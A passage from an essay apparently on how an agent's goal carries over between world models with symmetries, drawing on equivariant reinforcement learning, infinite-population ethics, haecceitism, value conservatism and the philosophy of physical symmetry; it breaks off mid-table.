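2. Improve the estimate with the Bellman update, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action: Qₙ₊₁(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Qₙ(s′, a′). The sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′.
3. Suppose the symmetries leave Qₙ unchanged, and compare the updates for (s, a) and (gs, ga). The immediate rewards are equal by assumption. Each next state s′ in the first case corresponds to gs′ in the second, with the same probability. The best values available from s′ and gs′ are also equal, since g only rearranges the actions. The symmetries therefore leave Qₙ₊₁ unchanged too.
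4. Repeated updates converge to Q\*, so the symmetries leave Q\* unchanged.

The third step relies on equal rewards. Suppose instead that the two-room robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it begins in room A and 0 for each step it begins in room B, with γ = 0.9. After one update, the best values available from A and B are 1 and 0. After two, they are 1.9 and 0.9, and they converge to 10 and 9 even though the rules are symmetric.

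So the theorem shows only that symmetric states with equal rewards have equal long-run values. It cannot establish that symmetric states should have equal value. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in their robot example, where they get symmetric transitions from physics, which works the same way whichever direction we call north, but have to impose symmetric rewards as an extra constraint. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists invariant rewards as a separate requirement.

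Imposing symmetry on a goal that lacks it can cause serious errors. In *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) write that real environments almost never fully satisfy the theorem's assumptions, often because of how the reward is designed. They study algorithms that assume symmetry anyway by averaging the rewards and transitions over the group. If this causes an error of at most δ in a single update, the optimal values can be wrong by up to δ/(1 − γ).

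For the two-room robot, averaging gives a reward of one half in each room, much as averaging its two translations did. The error in one step is at most one half, so the bound is 0.5/0.1 = 5. In the averaged model, every action in either room is worth 5, but staying in A is actually worth 10, so the error equals the bound. The symmetric reward removes the preference for room A, which is an improvement if that preference was a mistake, but a loss if someone had a good reason to want the robot there.

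### Two kinds of impartiality

The view runs into a different difficulty in models with infinitely many individuals. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman 2024) considers an infinite population with no natural order. A world assigns each person a number, which is their level of welfare. The states to be ranked are worlds, and the symmetries are permutations of the people. A permutation π turns a world w into a world π(w) that has the same pattern of welfare but with people in different positions.

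There are two ways to be impartial between people in such a model:

- **Anonymity:** w and π(w) are equally good, for every permutation π.
- **Permutation Invariance:** w is at least as good as v exactly when π(w) is at least as good as π(v), for every permutation π.

Under Anonymity, a world is as good as any rearrangement of it. Under Permutation Invariance, the ranking of two worlds stays the same when both are rearranged in the same way. Suppose there are only two people, Ann and Ben. Anonymity implies that a world where Ann has 5 and Ben has 1 is as good as one where Ann has 1 and Ben has 5. Permutation Invariance does not directly compare those two worlds, but it implies that if the first is better than a world where both have 3, then so is the second.

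The same distinction appeared in the test for harmless translation. Anonymity corresponds to U∘σ = U, and Permutation Invariance corresponds to the condition that U and U∘σ rank the options the same way. The equal-value view requires Anonymity, since w and π(w) differ only in who is who.

In a finite population, ranking worlds by total welfare satisfies both Anonymity and Strong Pareto, the principle that one world is better than another if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. In an infinite population, the two principles contradict each other. Label the people with the integers. In world w, everyone from person 0 upwards has welfare 1 and everyone below has 0. Shifting this pattern by one place gives a second world, where everyone from person 1 upwards has 1 and everyone else has 0. Anonymity implies that the two worlds are equally good. But Strong Pareto implies that w is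 better, because person 0 is better off in w and nobody is worse off.

Some philosophers respond by giving up Pareto principles. In *Infinite Utilitarianism*, Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004) attribute this response to Hamkins and Montero, who hold that worlds with the same structure are equally good. Lauwers and Vallentyne defend a Pareto principle, and I think they are right, because helping person 0 without making anyone worse off seems like an improvement.

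A rule can violate Anonymity without favouring anyone. Goodman and Lederman give the example of the rule that ranks one world above another only when Strong Pareto requires it, which satisfies Permutation Invariance. Askell explains that this is possible because a relation between two things can be qualitative without depending only on what each is like by itself. For example, a house can be next to another house without being next to an exact copy of that other house on the far side of the world. Similarly, someone is better off in the first of the two worlds above, and nobody is worse off. This is a qualitative fact about the pair, because we can state it without naming person 0.

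This means that the two formulations of Rabinowicz's principle may not be equivalent. One treats goodness as a property that each world has by itself, which implies Anonymity, the claim that exactly similar worlds are equally good. The other, Permutation Invariance, requires only that the truth of "x is better than y" not depend on who is who. Askell's argument about the president supports Permutation Invariance but not Anonymity.

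### Why the ranking must have gaps

Even Permutation Invariance has a cost. Goodman and Lederman give a proof, which they credit to Askell, that it cannot hold together with Strong Pareto if the ranking is complete. A complete ranking leaves no gaps: for any two worlds, one is better or they are equally good. To follow the proof, number the people 1, 2, 3 and so on, and consider three worlds:

| World | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 | … |
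|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| v | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| w⁻ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

1. By Strong Pareto, w is better than w⁻, since person 1 is better off and everyone else has the same welfare.
2. Swap person 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. This turns w into v and v into w. If w were better than v, then by Permutation Invariance v would be better than w, which is impossible. The same argument shows that v cannot be better than w. In a complete ranking, they must therefore be equally good.
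3. Since v is as good as w, and w is better than w⁻, v is better than w⁻.
4. Now leave person 1 alone and swap 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on. This turns v into w⁻ and w⁻ into v. By Permutation Invariance, w⁻ is better than v, which contradicts step 3.

Each of these swaps has finite order, so an invariant and complete ranking must treat a world and its swapped version as equally good, as in finite models. But doing one swap after the other turns w into w⁻, and repeating this combined permutation never returns everyone to their place. The agent on the endless line avoided the problem because its model had shifts but no swaps, so it could consistently prefer cells further right.

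A utility function produces a complete ranking. So if an agent has a utility function over worlds like these and respects Strong Pareto, some permutation of the people will change its ranking, and it therefore matters which translation the agent adopts.

An agent without a utility function can avoid valuing indistinguishable states equally by leaving some worlds unranked relative to each other. Two worlds are incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other. Suppose the agent treats w and v as incomparable, and its ranking satisfies Permutation Invariance. Then all translations that differ by a permutation of people give the same ranking, including which worlds are incomparable, so the choice among them is harmless even though w and v do not have equal value.

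So harmless translation requires only the weaker condition. The two conditions are equivalent when the ranking is complete and the symmetry has finite order, which always holds for a utility function on a finite model. In infinite models or with incomplete rankings, equal value is a stronger requirement than harmlessness.

### How many gaps there must be

The rule based on Strong Pareto alone leaves far more pairs of worlds unranked than it needs to. For example, it cannot rank a world where a thousand people have welfare 1 and everyone else has 0 above a world where only one person, who is not among the thousand, has 1. Goodman and Lederman therefore look for the largest ranking that their principles allow, meaning one that includes every judgement of the form "w is at least as good as v" made by any ranking the principles allow.

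If the only welfare levels are 0 and 1, Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance determine the ranking of worlds. World w is at least as good as v exactly when only finitely many people are better off in v and at least as many are better off in w. The thousand people now outweigh the one. Worlds w and v in the table remain incomparable because infinitely many people are better off in each.

With more welfare levels, the largest ranking adds up everyone's gains and losses. World w is at least as good as v if the differences, w's levels minus v's, add up to the same non-negative number in every order, or to positive infinity in every order. Goodman and Lederman prove this for worlds that each contain only finitely many different levels. Their proof also requires Quasi-Independence, the principle that if w is at least as good as v, this remains true when we average each of them, person by person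 and in the same proportions, with any third world.

The result depends on Quasi-Independence, which is a substantive assumption because it rules out some forms of egalitarianism. Suppose the odd-numbered people have 2 in one world and the even-numbered people have 1 in another, with everyone else at 0. The summing rule cannot compare these worlds. Without Quasi-Independence, another permissible ranking can place the first higher because each gain of 2 is larger than each loss of 1. The result also fails if a single world can contain infinitely many different levels.

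Under the largest ranking, the equal-value view still holds when only finitely many people change places, even in an infinite world. Goodman and Lederman do not assume this. It follows because the ranking compares all worlds that differ for only finitely many people, and Permutation Invariance then implies that the original and rearranged worlds are equally good.

### Whether the gaps are acceptable

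Goodman and Lederman think it is at least an open question whether we should expect a complete ranking of infinite worlds, given how many impossibility results there are. Some complete rankings satisfy Strong Pareto and treat finite exchanges as neutral, but economists have shown that nobody can explicitly describe one, so an agent could not use one to make decisions.

The gaps might also make little difference in practice. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, point out that if we can affect only a finite part of an infinite universe, some ways of extending ethics to infinite worlds let us ignore the rest. The summing rule is one of them, because everyone beyond our reach contributes a difference of zero. The rule can therefore rank all our options.

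Askell doubts that we can rely on having finite effects, and cites an argument by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius that our causal influence would naturally be infinite in a universe with an infinite future. Suppose an agent can cure fifty sick people or leave them sick. Curing them will change which children some of them have, and eventually the whole future population will be different. Either way, infinitely many future people have welfare 1 and infinitely many have welfare 0. Askell's principles, which extend the argument above to worlds with different populations, imply that the two outcomes are incomparable.

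This means a theory of right action gives little guidance. If an act is wrong only when some alternative has a better outcome, the agent may cure the fifty or leave them sick. If an act is permissible only when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative, the agent may do neither. The first rule looks worse with a third option. If the agent could also cure the fifty in a way that harms fifty of their descendants, the rule would forbid this, because simply curing them is better, but it would still allow the agent to leave them sick. Askell argues that theories based on duties or rights face related puzzles. If our effects are infinite, the gaps seem to me a serious drawback.

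There is also an argument against incomparability in general. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) imagine that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so if we make the artist's life slightly better. A fair coin toss will determine the lives of two people. In the first lottery, one becomes an artist and the other a banker, and the toss determines who gets which life. In the second, both get the slightly improved artist's life if the coin lands heads, and both become bankers if it lands tails.

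The second lottery looks better for each person, because it gives them the same even chance of being a banker and a better life if they are an artist instead. Yet each of its outcomes is incomparable with each outcome of the first. Plausibly, one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. If so, the second lottery is not better. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that incomparability forces us to give up one of two very plausible principles, and they say their argument can also apply to benefits to different infinite populations.

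They suggest that defenders of incomparability should give up the principle about outcomes. This is easiest for people who understand a gap as indeterminacy between several complete rankings. Each ranking puts the two lives in some order, and the second lottery is better whichever order that is. So we can say that the second lottery is better, even though none of its outcomes is definitely better than any outcome of the first. An agent with several translations of its goal is in a similar position, since each translation gives a complete ranking and some options may rank higher under all of them.

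## The view that it can matter which individual is which

The two-room robot could stop preferring room A without making anyone worse off. Preferences about people are harder to dismiss. Suppose a robot looks after two sick women for a man named Tom. One is his wife, Clara, and the other is an exact copy of her, down to the memories. The robot's model has no information that distinguishes the women, so swapping them is a symmetry. There is medicine for only one of them, and Tom wants Clara to have it. His goal fails the test for harmless translation. The equal-value view implies that he should not have this goal, which few husbands would accept.

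Siding with Tom may mean holding that two qualitatively identical outcomes can differ in value because they differ in which individual is which. We need to ask whether outcomes can differ only in this way before asking whether anyone may care about the difference.

### Whether there are two possibilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haecceitism* (2015) begins with a history of the world that matches the real one in every qualitative respect, but in which your place is taken by Double, a different individual with all your physical and mental qualities. It also describes a pair of twins who swap roles, so that the firstborn is born second and everything else stays the same. Haecceitism is the view that the world could differ in such ways without differing qualitatively. A haecceity is the property of being a particular individual, such as being Napoleon. Anti-haecceitists think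 that describing the twins as swapped does not describe a second possibility.

Anti-haecceitists can accept that two things might be exactly alike. The philosopher Max Black imagined a world containing only two iron spheres with all the same qualities. An anti-haecceitist can agree that there are two spheres and deny only that there is another possible world in which they have swapped places.

Haecceitists often appeal to what we can imagine. David Lewis suggested that we can imagine living as either of two twins while the world as a whole stays the same. Roderick Chisholm argued in small steps. Adam died at 930 and Noah at 950, but Adam could have died at 931 and Noah at 949. If each could then have been slightly different again, enough steps would lead to a world just like ours in which Adam has all of Noah's qualities and Noah has all of Adam's. One can resist this argument by denying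 that whatever would have been possible in slightly different circumstances is possible as things are.

Other intuitions favour anti-haecceitism. Graeme Forbes asks us to suppose that the steel tower in Paris is a different tower from the actual one, though it has the same metal, design, designer and history. It is hard to see what the difference would be. Forbes takes this as a sign that differences in identity must rest on differences in quality, but critics worry that he assumes what he is trying to prove.

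If anti-haecceitism is true, some ambiguities in translation are not real. Two complete histories that differ only in who is who would be a single possibility that appears twice in the model, and nobody can coherently give one outcome two utilities. But haecceitism alone would not justify a preference like Tom's, because someone can believe there are two possibilities and still think nobody has a reason to prefer one to the other.

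### Whether it is rational to care

The philosopher Caspar Hare has proposed a principle that rules out such preferences. Suppose one complete qualitative description fits both S₁ and S₁\*, and another fits both S₂ and S₂\*. Under this principle, anyone who prefers S₁ to S₂ must also prefer S₁\* to S₂\*.

To apply the principle to Tom, suppose that the two women are alike in every way, including their pasts. Let S₁ be the outcome where Clara recovers and S₂ the outcome where her copy does. The same description fits both, so we can let S₁\* be the outcome where the copy recovers and S₂\* the one where Clara does. If Tom prefers Clara's recovery to the copy's, he must also prefer the copy's recovery to Clara's. Nobody can prefer each of two outcomes to the other, so the principle forbids him to prefer either one. It is more demanding than universalizability because it covers all preferences,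 including those that make no claim about what is good overall.

Hare defends his principle by imagining someone who has heard all the qualitative facts about the options, "in glorious detail", and still wants to know more before choosing. The blog post *anti haecceitism and personal concerns* (2011) asks whether rationality requires this principle. The person Hare imagines sounds odd if the options concern strangers, much like someone who needs to know whether the president is Obama or an exact duplicate. But it seems natural for Tom to ask whether the woman who will recover is his wife.

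### What love is about

Rønnow-Rasmussen (2007), in *Love, Value and Supervenience*, argues that we love people rather than their properties. If Tom's love is for Clara in particular, no copy can take her place, however similar. This is puzzling because we usually have attitudes to things because of their properties. For example, we admire people for their wit or courage, and these properties justify the admiration. If someone claimed to admire a person but denied that admiration needs any justification, we would think they had misunderstood what admiration is.

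Rønnow-Rasmussen's solution is that, in love, a person's properties identify whom we love without justifying our love. His wife is clever, unselfish and considerate, and these qualities are reasons to favour her in various ways. If she lost them, those reasons would disappear, but he might still love her.

One objection is that people fall out of love while still knowing who the other person is, which seems impossible if love is for the person regardless of their properties. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that the causes of an attitude need not be part of what it is about, so a change in someone's character can end another person's love for them even if that love was not for their character.

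When someone writes down a goal, a description in it can identify an individual or give the reason for caring about them. Suppose Tom tells the robot to look after the woman with a scar on her left hand. If the scar is his reason for caring, another woman with the same scar gives him the same reason, and the robot should look after both. If he mentions the scar only to show whom he means, his description isn't specific enough, and the robot should ask which woman he meant. A goal that depends only on qualities in the model has the same value throughout each orbit, because a symmetry preserves all those qualities, but the value of a goal that depends on a particular individual may vary within an orbit.

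### Valuing particular things

People can have a similar attitude to objects and institutions. The philosopher G. A. Cohen began to defend this attitude after someone proposed that his Oxford college, All Souls, accept outside funding, according to Michael Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to a collection of Cohen's essays. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He argues partly that we can value something as the particular thing it is, not merely for the value in it. He distinguishes this from valuing something because of its special relation to us.

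Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, separates three views about when we have reason to preserve something, even if we could replace it with something just as good:

- Existential conservatism, which Nebel attributes to Cohen, applies to every existing thing that is valuable apart from its consequences.
- Attitudinal conservatism, which comes from Samuel Scheffler, applies to valuable things that we ourselves value.
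- Object-affecting conservatism, Nebel's own proposal, applies to things worth caring about for their own sake, when and because preserving them is good for them.

Nebel agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things and not only about their value, but doubts that existential conservatism follows. Suppose you lose a dress that belonged to Princess Diana but acquire another of hers that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. It is not obvious that you have much to regret, even if you never saw the first dress as a mere container of value.

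Existential conservatism also seems to give us a reason to keep a chalk drawing on a pavement forever, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one could replace it. Another problem is that it favours whatever exists now. If we could exchange a fake second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* for the lost original, it would give us a reason to keep the fake but no reason to recover the original.

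Attitudinal conservatism deals with these cases better, since we are not usually attached to a single sensation or to a fake we have only just discovered. Nebel objects that it covers too little. Someone who does not value opera still has some reason not to let it disappear, and we would have reason to save a great work of art that nobody had yet appreciated. Scheffler also holds that we can value only what we are acquainted with, so his view does not easily explain why we should protect a distant planet or an untouched wilderness.

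Nebel's own view starts from the idea that what is good for one person is a different quantity from what is good for another. Creating a new person therefore does not give back what the old one lost, whereas replacing a 3-gram object with another 3-gram object leaves us with as much mass as before. Death can be bad for someone because a longer life would have been better for them, but many philosophers think it cannot be better for someone to be created than never to exist. If they are right, concern for people's good is a reason to preserve them but not to create replacements.

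In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) objects that Nebel's view does not explain why we should want a lost thing back at the expense of its replacement. The replacement may also be worth caring about for its own sake, and the harm to the original is already done. Quigley instead explains the bias by our attachment to things that are part of our lives, an attachment that fades gradually after we lose them.

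Clara and her copy both exist and have value, and each has a life that can go well or badly. Existential and object-affecting conservatism therefore count against killing either woman to create a better one, but they give us as much reason to save the copy as to save Clara. Of Nebel's three views, only attitudinal conservatism lets Tom favour Clara, because he is attached to her and not to the copy.

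In a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Bader doubts that Cohen's view is really about particular things. Bader reads Cohen as giving existing things extra value. Suppose a statue is worth 10 and gets a bonus of 2 for existing, which makes 12. We should then refuse to replace it with a statue worth 11. But once the new statue exists, it gets the bonus too and is worth 13, so we should be glad of the replacement even though we should have refused it.

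Bader also considers an object that will be replaced no matter what we do. On Cohen's view, we need not regret this, because the bias applies equally to the replacement. It would be strange to start regretting it just because we can choose between two replacements. But if we have no regrets in that case either, the bias is about whether the object is replaced, not what replaces it. Bader thinks a more promising view is that existing things have a status we should respect. This is close to Nebel's view, and it too leaves Clara and her copy on a par.

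### What the equal-value view can allow

People who think that indistinguishable states have equal value can still accept much of what Tom believes. Rønnow-Rasmussen considers the idea that a beloved person is valuable *for* the one who loves them, not more valuable overall. We can universalize this claim by applying it to anyone who stands in exactly the same relation to someone else. If the copy had a husband exactly like Tom, each man would have the same reason to want his own wife to recover. Some philosophers, including G. E. Moore, reject the notion of value for someone, but those who accept it can allow Tom's preference without giving up universalizability.

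Another response is to replace universalizability with a weaker principle, supervenience. As Rønnow-Rasmussen understands it, supervenience requires only that a thing's value depend on its other features, so that anything else with the relevant features is valuable too. Those features might include having shared a past with Tom, which may be true of only one person.

It is disputed whether supervenience requires less. *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism* formulates it in qualitative terms and applies it to reasons as well as moral worth. For example, you cannot have a reason to run for the bus on one occasion but not on another if the two situations are qualitatively the same. On that formulation, sharing a past with Tom can matter only under a description that does not name him.

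The best response seems to be that Clara and her copy were never exactly alike. Clara married Tom, whereas the copy only seems to remember marrying him. We can state this difference without names, since one woman married the man who is now looking for medicine and the other did not. They are interchangeable in the robot's model only because it leaves out their past. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) makes a similar point about Cohen's examples, many of which we can explain by treating historical significance as a source of value.

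If history explains Tom's preference, his case does not show that identity matters apart from qualities. A further difficulty, raised by Rønnow-Rasmussen, is that it always makes sense to ask what makes something valuable, and "nothing does" is not an intelligible answer. If Clara's history and other properties only identify her, they cannot be the answer either.

One solution is that Tom's love makes some of Clara's properties sources of value, even if he cannot say which ones. Another is that value can depend directly on an individual, so "Clara herself" is a good enough answer. Rønnow-Rasmussen sees no immediate objection to this second solution, though it departs from the usual assumption that value depends on properties. It would also allow Tom to prefer Clara to a copy whose history was exactly like hers.

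### Individuals who are alike only for a time

To see whether anything besides history matters, we need individuals whose histories match too. Adams (1979), in *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity*, imagines two exactly similar globes, Castor and Pollux, with exactly similar inhabitants. In one possible future only Castor ceases to exist, and in another only Pollux does. The two futures have the same qualitative description, but for someone on Castor, the difference is between "being annihilated and somebody else being annihilated instead".

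Murphy (2025), in *Haecceitism and Symmetry-Breaking*, considers cases like this the most powerful apparent counterexamples to anti-haecceitism. In Murphy's version, Castor and Pollux are spheres, and there are three possible worlds:

| World | How long Castor exists | How long Pollux exists |
|---|---|---|
| Alef | 1 second | 1 second |
| Bet | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| Gimel | 1 second | 2 seconds |

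Murphy gives two arguments that Bet and Gimel are both possible if Alef is. The first is that all three worlds seem to have the same first half-second, so if that half-second can continue as in Alef, it should be able to continue in the other two ways. The second supposes that each sphere has its own chance of ceasing to exist, independent of what happens to the other, so either could outlast the other.

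Anti-haecceitists can resist these arguments, but Murphy finds serious problems with each way of doing so. They might say that Bet and Gimel are the same possibility under two descriptions. Murphy thinks this is credible only if material things do not determinately exist, because if there really is a sphere in front of an observer, there is a particular sphere that the observer could name. Or they might say that only one of the two worlds is possible. But if Castor can outlast Pollux and Pollux can never outlast Castor, then whenever Castor ceases to exist, Pollux must too, even with no causal connection between them.

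A third response is that Bet and Gimel are both impossible because a world where one sphere outlasts the other would contain two other spheres instead of Castor and Pollux. Murphy argues that this response works on some theories of time, such as those on which the future is always settled in every respect, but not on others.

The response is also hard to accept when applied to people, because it makes who exists now depend on what happens later. Adams imagines a twin whose life is exactly like his own until they are 27, when Adams dreams of a dragon with ten horns and the twin dreams of one with seven. At 22 they are already two people, and Adams argues that which of them is which cannot depend on a dream five years later. This seems right, and it supports treating the two futures as different possibilities.

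Suppose the robot has to choose a translation while two people are still exactly alike, but only one of them will later be hurt. Swapping them leaves the present state unchanged, but the test for whether the choice is harmless covers every state that the robot's options can lead to. The swap exchanges the state where only the first person is hurt with the state where only the second is. If the robot's goal gives these states different utilities, its choice of translation is not harmless.

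Whether the problem affects a particular decision depends on the options. Suppose an accident will hurt one of the two people, each with probability one half, and the robot's goal has utility 1 if a particular one of them is unhurt and 0 otherwise. If the robot can only prevent the accident or let it happen, preventing it has an expected utility of 1 and letting it happen has an expected utility of 1/2 under either translation. But suppose the robot can shield just one person, leaving the other with the same chance of injury as before. Shielding the first person has an expected utility of 1 under one translation and 1/2 under the other, and shielding the second reverses these values. The translations agree about options that treat the two people alike but can disagree about options that single one out.

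Waiting until the two people differ does not solve the problem. After the accident, the robot can tell the injured person from the uninjured one, but it still has no evidence about which of them its goal was about.

An agent that serves someone who is attached to a particular person therefore needs a link to that person that the model's structure does not supply. Adams's example of the two globes illustrates one possible link. People on Castor can say "this globe" and mean Castor, while their twins on Pollux use the same words and mean Pollux. Which globe they mean depends on where they are, not on any quality of the globes. If someone on neither globe uses "Castor" and "Pollux" only to mean "one globe" and "the other", they have not specified which is which.

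Tom's robot is in a similar position if it has only his utility function and two models in which the women are interchangeable. Tom could supply the link by pointing to Clara and telling the robot that he means her. The robot would then have to keep track of her when it adopts a new model.

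## The view that a model's symmetry may omit what people care about

Tom's wife and her copy were interchangeable only in the robot's model, which did not record which of them had married him. On a third view, such cases are normal. A symmetry is a property of a description, so it shows only that the description does not distinguish the exchanged states, which may still differ in ways people care about.

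An online essay on changes of world model gives the example of an agent that makes diamonds. The only carbon it has encountered is carbon-12, the common form. In its training, carbon-12 diamonds counted as good, while other arrangements of carbon-12 and anything made of other elements counted as bad. The agent then gets some carbon-13, whose atoms have one more neutron. Everything it has learned fits both a rule that counts a carbon-13 diamond as good, because the atoms are carbon in the right arrangement, and a rule that counts it as bad, because carbon-12 is the only material that has ever counted as good.

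The agent can map carbon-13 either to "carbon" or to "another element" in its old model. De Blanc's score would probably favour "carbon", because carbon-13 forms the same chemical bonds and the old model would predict its behaviour well. But the score is enough to decide the question only if materials that behave alike are equally valuable. A jeweller might agree with that, but a physicist who needs crystals free of carbon-13's magnetic nuclei would not.

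The essay concludes that no formal method can determine what the agent should do, and that any method that gives an answer relies on a hidden extra assumption. However, the agent can use further values to decide. If the diamond is for a wedding ring, the agent can ask whether carbon-13 would make the ring any worse. An agent that also cares about beauty has some reason to accept carbon-13, while one that cares about purity has some reason to reject it. The agent's designers may also have preferences about how its goal should extend to new cases. An agent with many goals may therefore find the problem easier than an agent with one simple goal.

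Some extensions that fit the training are plainly unreasonable, such as a rule that accepts carbon-13 diamonds only on Tuesdays. But rejecting that rule still depends on a value judgement, namely that the day of the week is irrelevant to a diamond's value.

### Exact and relevant similarity

The principle of universalizability faces a similar difficulty. Rabinowicz (1979), in *The Universalizability Dilemma*, quotes a version of it from the philosopher John Hospers. The principle implies that if an act is wrong for someone else, it is wrong for you in exactly the same circumstances. But no two people are ever in exactly the same circumstances, so the principle seems useless. We could relax it to cover circumstances that are similar in relevant respects, but the principle does not specify which respects are relevant.

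The two-room robot seems to escape the first half of this dilemma only because its model includes so little that rooms A and B are exactly alike in it. Suppose two real rooms each have twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether there is a window, and each feature is independently present or absent with equal probability. The rooms will match on all twenty about once in a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A model that includes only one of the features will represent them as alike half the time.

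Exact similarity is therefore rare in the world but common in small models. Whoever builds a model chooses what to include, usually in order to predict something. We can almost never draw a conclusion by applying the equal-value view to the world itself, and if we apply it to a model, we assume that whatever the builder left out is irrelevant to value.

This is not an argument against universalizability itself, because Askell's example of the two presidents is about someone who knows every qualitative fact about two worlds, and no robot's model includes all those facts.

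### A challenge from physics

It might help to define symmetry so that it never exchanges states that really differ. Physics is a natural place to look for such a definition, because physicists often treat solutions related by a symmetry as descriptions of the same situation. They use the term gauge freedom for a choice of description that corresponds to no difference in the world.

Belot (2013), in *Symmetry and Equivalence*, challenges readers to find a general formal definition of symmetry under which two solutions of a theory are related by a symmetry exactly when they are physically equivalent. Two solutions are physically equivalent if each represents any given situation as well as the other does. The simplest definition counts any one-to-one transformation that always turns solutions into solutions as a symmetry. This definition fails because a transformation that swaps any two solutions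 and leaves the others alone would count as a symmetry, making any two solutions of any theory equivalent.

Mathematicians have stricter definitions. A classical symmetry, for example, must come from a smooth change of the theory's variables, such as position and time. Belot shows that this is still too generous. One of the counterexamples is a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on an ideal spring. In suitable units, the weight's position x obeys the law x″ = −x, where x″ is its acceleration. In other words, the further the weight is from the centre, the harder the spring pulls it back. Now add c sin t to the position at each time t, where c is any constant. The acceleration of c sin t is −c sin t, so

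(x + c sin t)″ = −x − c sin t = −(x + c sin t).

The new motion therefore obeys the same law. The transformation turns a weight at rest in the centre (x = 0) into one that moves back and forth forever. If symmetry implied physical equivalence, nobody could sensibly want the weight to stop moving.

Another definition allows only Hamiltonian symmetries, which preserve the system's energy function. This rules out the spring example, because a moving weight has more energy than one at rest. But a Hamiltonian symmetry can turn a planet's circular orbit into a long, narrow one with the same longest diameter, and anyone living on the planet would notice. If its distance from a star like the Sun varied between 0.2 and 1.8 times the Earth's, the sunlight would be 81 times as strong at the nearest point as at the furthest. In other cases the definition is too strict. It excludes the change from a system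 at rest to the same system moving at a constant speed, which Belot thinks we should treat as physically equivalent. Belot is pessimistic about finding a definition that works, but does not prove that none can.

Fletcher (2018), in *On Surplus Structure Arguments*, replies that this pessimism is justified only if we insist on a purely formal definition. He replaces the single requirement with two. First, if two models can represent the same situations, they must be related by a transformation that preserves both the laws and everything observable. Second, if two models are isomorphic as mathematical objects, they can represent the same situations. Adding c sin t to the weight's position does not qualify as a transformation under the first requirement, because position is observable. De Blanc's requirement about sensor readings has the same effect in an agent's model. If a sensor reports the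 weight's position, no structure-preserving translation can match a weight at rest with a moving one.

We then need to know what is observable, and the answer can change. Before 1956, physicists commonly assumed that there is no absolute distinction between left and right in nature. C. S. Wu and colleagues then found such a distinction in the radioactive decay of cobalt-60. Fletcher thinks we have to revise our views about symmetries together with our views about what is observable, in light of new experiments and arguments.

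Fletcher also distinguishes two ways of acting on a symmetry. We can merge the states it exchanges, or we can keep them separate and treat them as equivalent. If we doubt that the symmetry is exact, the second is better because it is easier to undo. The same advice seems sensible for agents. If the robot merges A and B into a single state, "in a room at 20 degrees", it will have nowhere to record a difference it discovers later.

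Another reply to Belot defends the link between symmetry and equivalence for models that represent whole possible worlds. The counterexamples depend on how scientists use their models, and scientists usually model only part of the world. For instance, someone studying a weight on a spring can measure its position against the laboratory bench, which the equation leaves out. Drawing conclusions about whole worlds from the counterexamples would require further assumptions, and according to this reply, no published counterexample satisfies them all. This may preserve the link for models of whole worlds, but it does not help much with a robot whose model contains only two rooms.

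Two models can represent the same situations even when those situations differ from one another. In *Symmetries and Representation*, Hall and Murgueitio Ramírez (2024) argue that we should separate what a model can represent from whether the situations it represents are indiscernible. For example, a plan of one housing estate can also serve as a plan of another with the same layout, but there are still two estates, and their residents will care which one the council demolishes.

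### The cost of assuming a symmetry that does not hold

The bound that Chang and colleagues give for the cost of averaging rewards and transitions over a symmetry that does not hold depends on two discrepancies for each state s and action a:

- ε_R(s, a) is the difference between the true reward and the averaged reward.
- ε_P(s, a) is the difference between the true and averaged probabilities of the next state. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no possible next state in common.

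If no reward is larger than R_max in size, no long-run value can be larger than V_max = R_max/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The error in a single update is then at most

δ(s, a) = ε_R(s, a) + 2γ V_max ε_P(s, a),

and dividing the largest δ by 1 − γ gives the bound on the long-run values, as before.

With γ = 0.99 and correct transitions, a reward discrepancy of 0.1 therefore permits an error of up to 0.1/0.01 = 10. An error can be as large as the bound allows, as in the earlier example of averaging the two-room robot's rewards.

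The bound is much weaker when the transitions are wrong. If rewards are at most 1 in size, V_max is 100. A transition discrepancy of 0.01 then makes δ equal to 2 × 0.99 × 100 × 0.01 = 1.98, so the long-run values could be wrong by up to 198. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing, since every value lies between −100 and 100 and no error could exceed 200.

Chang and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal on a 15-by-15 grid. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for each step that doesn't reach it. The state contains only the agent's coordinates and the goal's. On an empty grid, rotating everything by 90 degrees is a symmetry. Obstacles in fixed positions break this symmetry, but the state does not include them.

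The researchers compared their selective learner, which drops the symmetry assumption where it seems to fail, with an ordinary learner, one that always assumed the symmetry, and two that assumed it approximately. They trained each for 100,000 steps with five random seeds. On the empty grid, the selective learner did as well as the strictly symmetric one. As the number of obstacles increased, the strictly symmetric learner got worse much faster than the others, while the selective learner continued to do well.

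In another version, with 10 or 30 obstacles, the agent could pass through half of them with a penalty of 0.5, so those obstacles broke the symmetry only through the rewards. The selective learner again did best. It also did best with 40 obstacles and moves that went astray 35% of the time. The strictly symmetric learner did reasonably well there too, because the agent sometimes slipped past an obstacle by chance.

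The results for simulated robots were more mixed:

| Task | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
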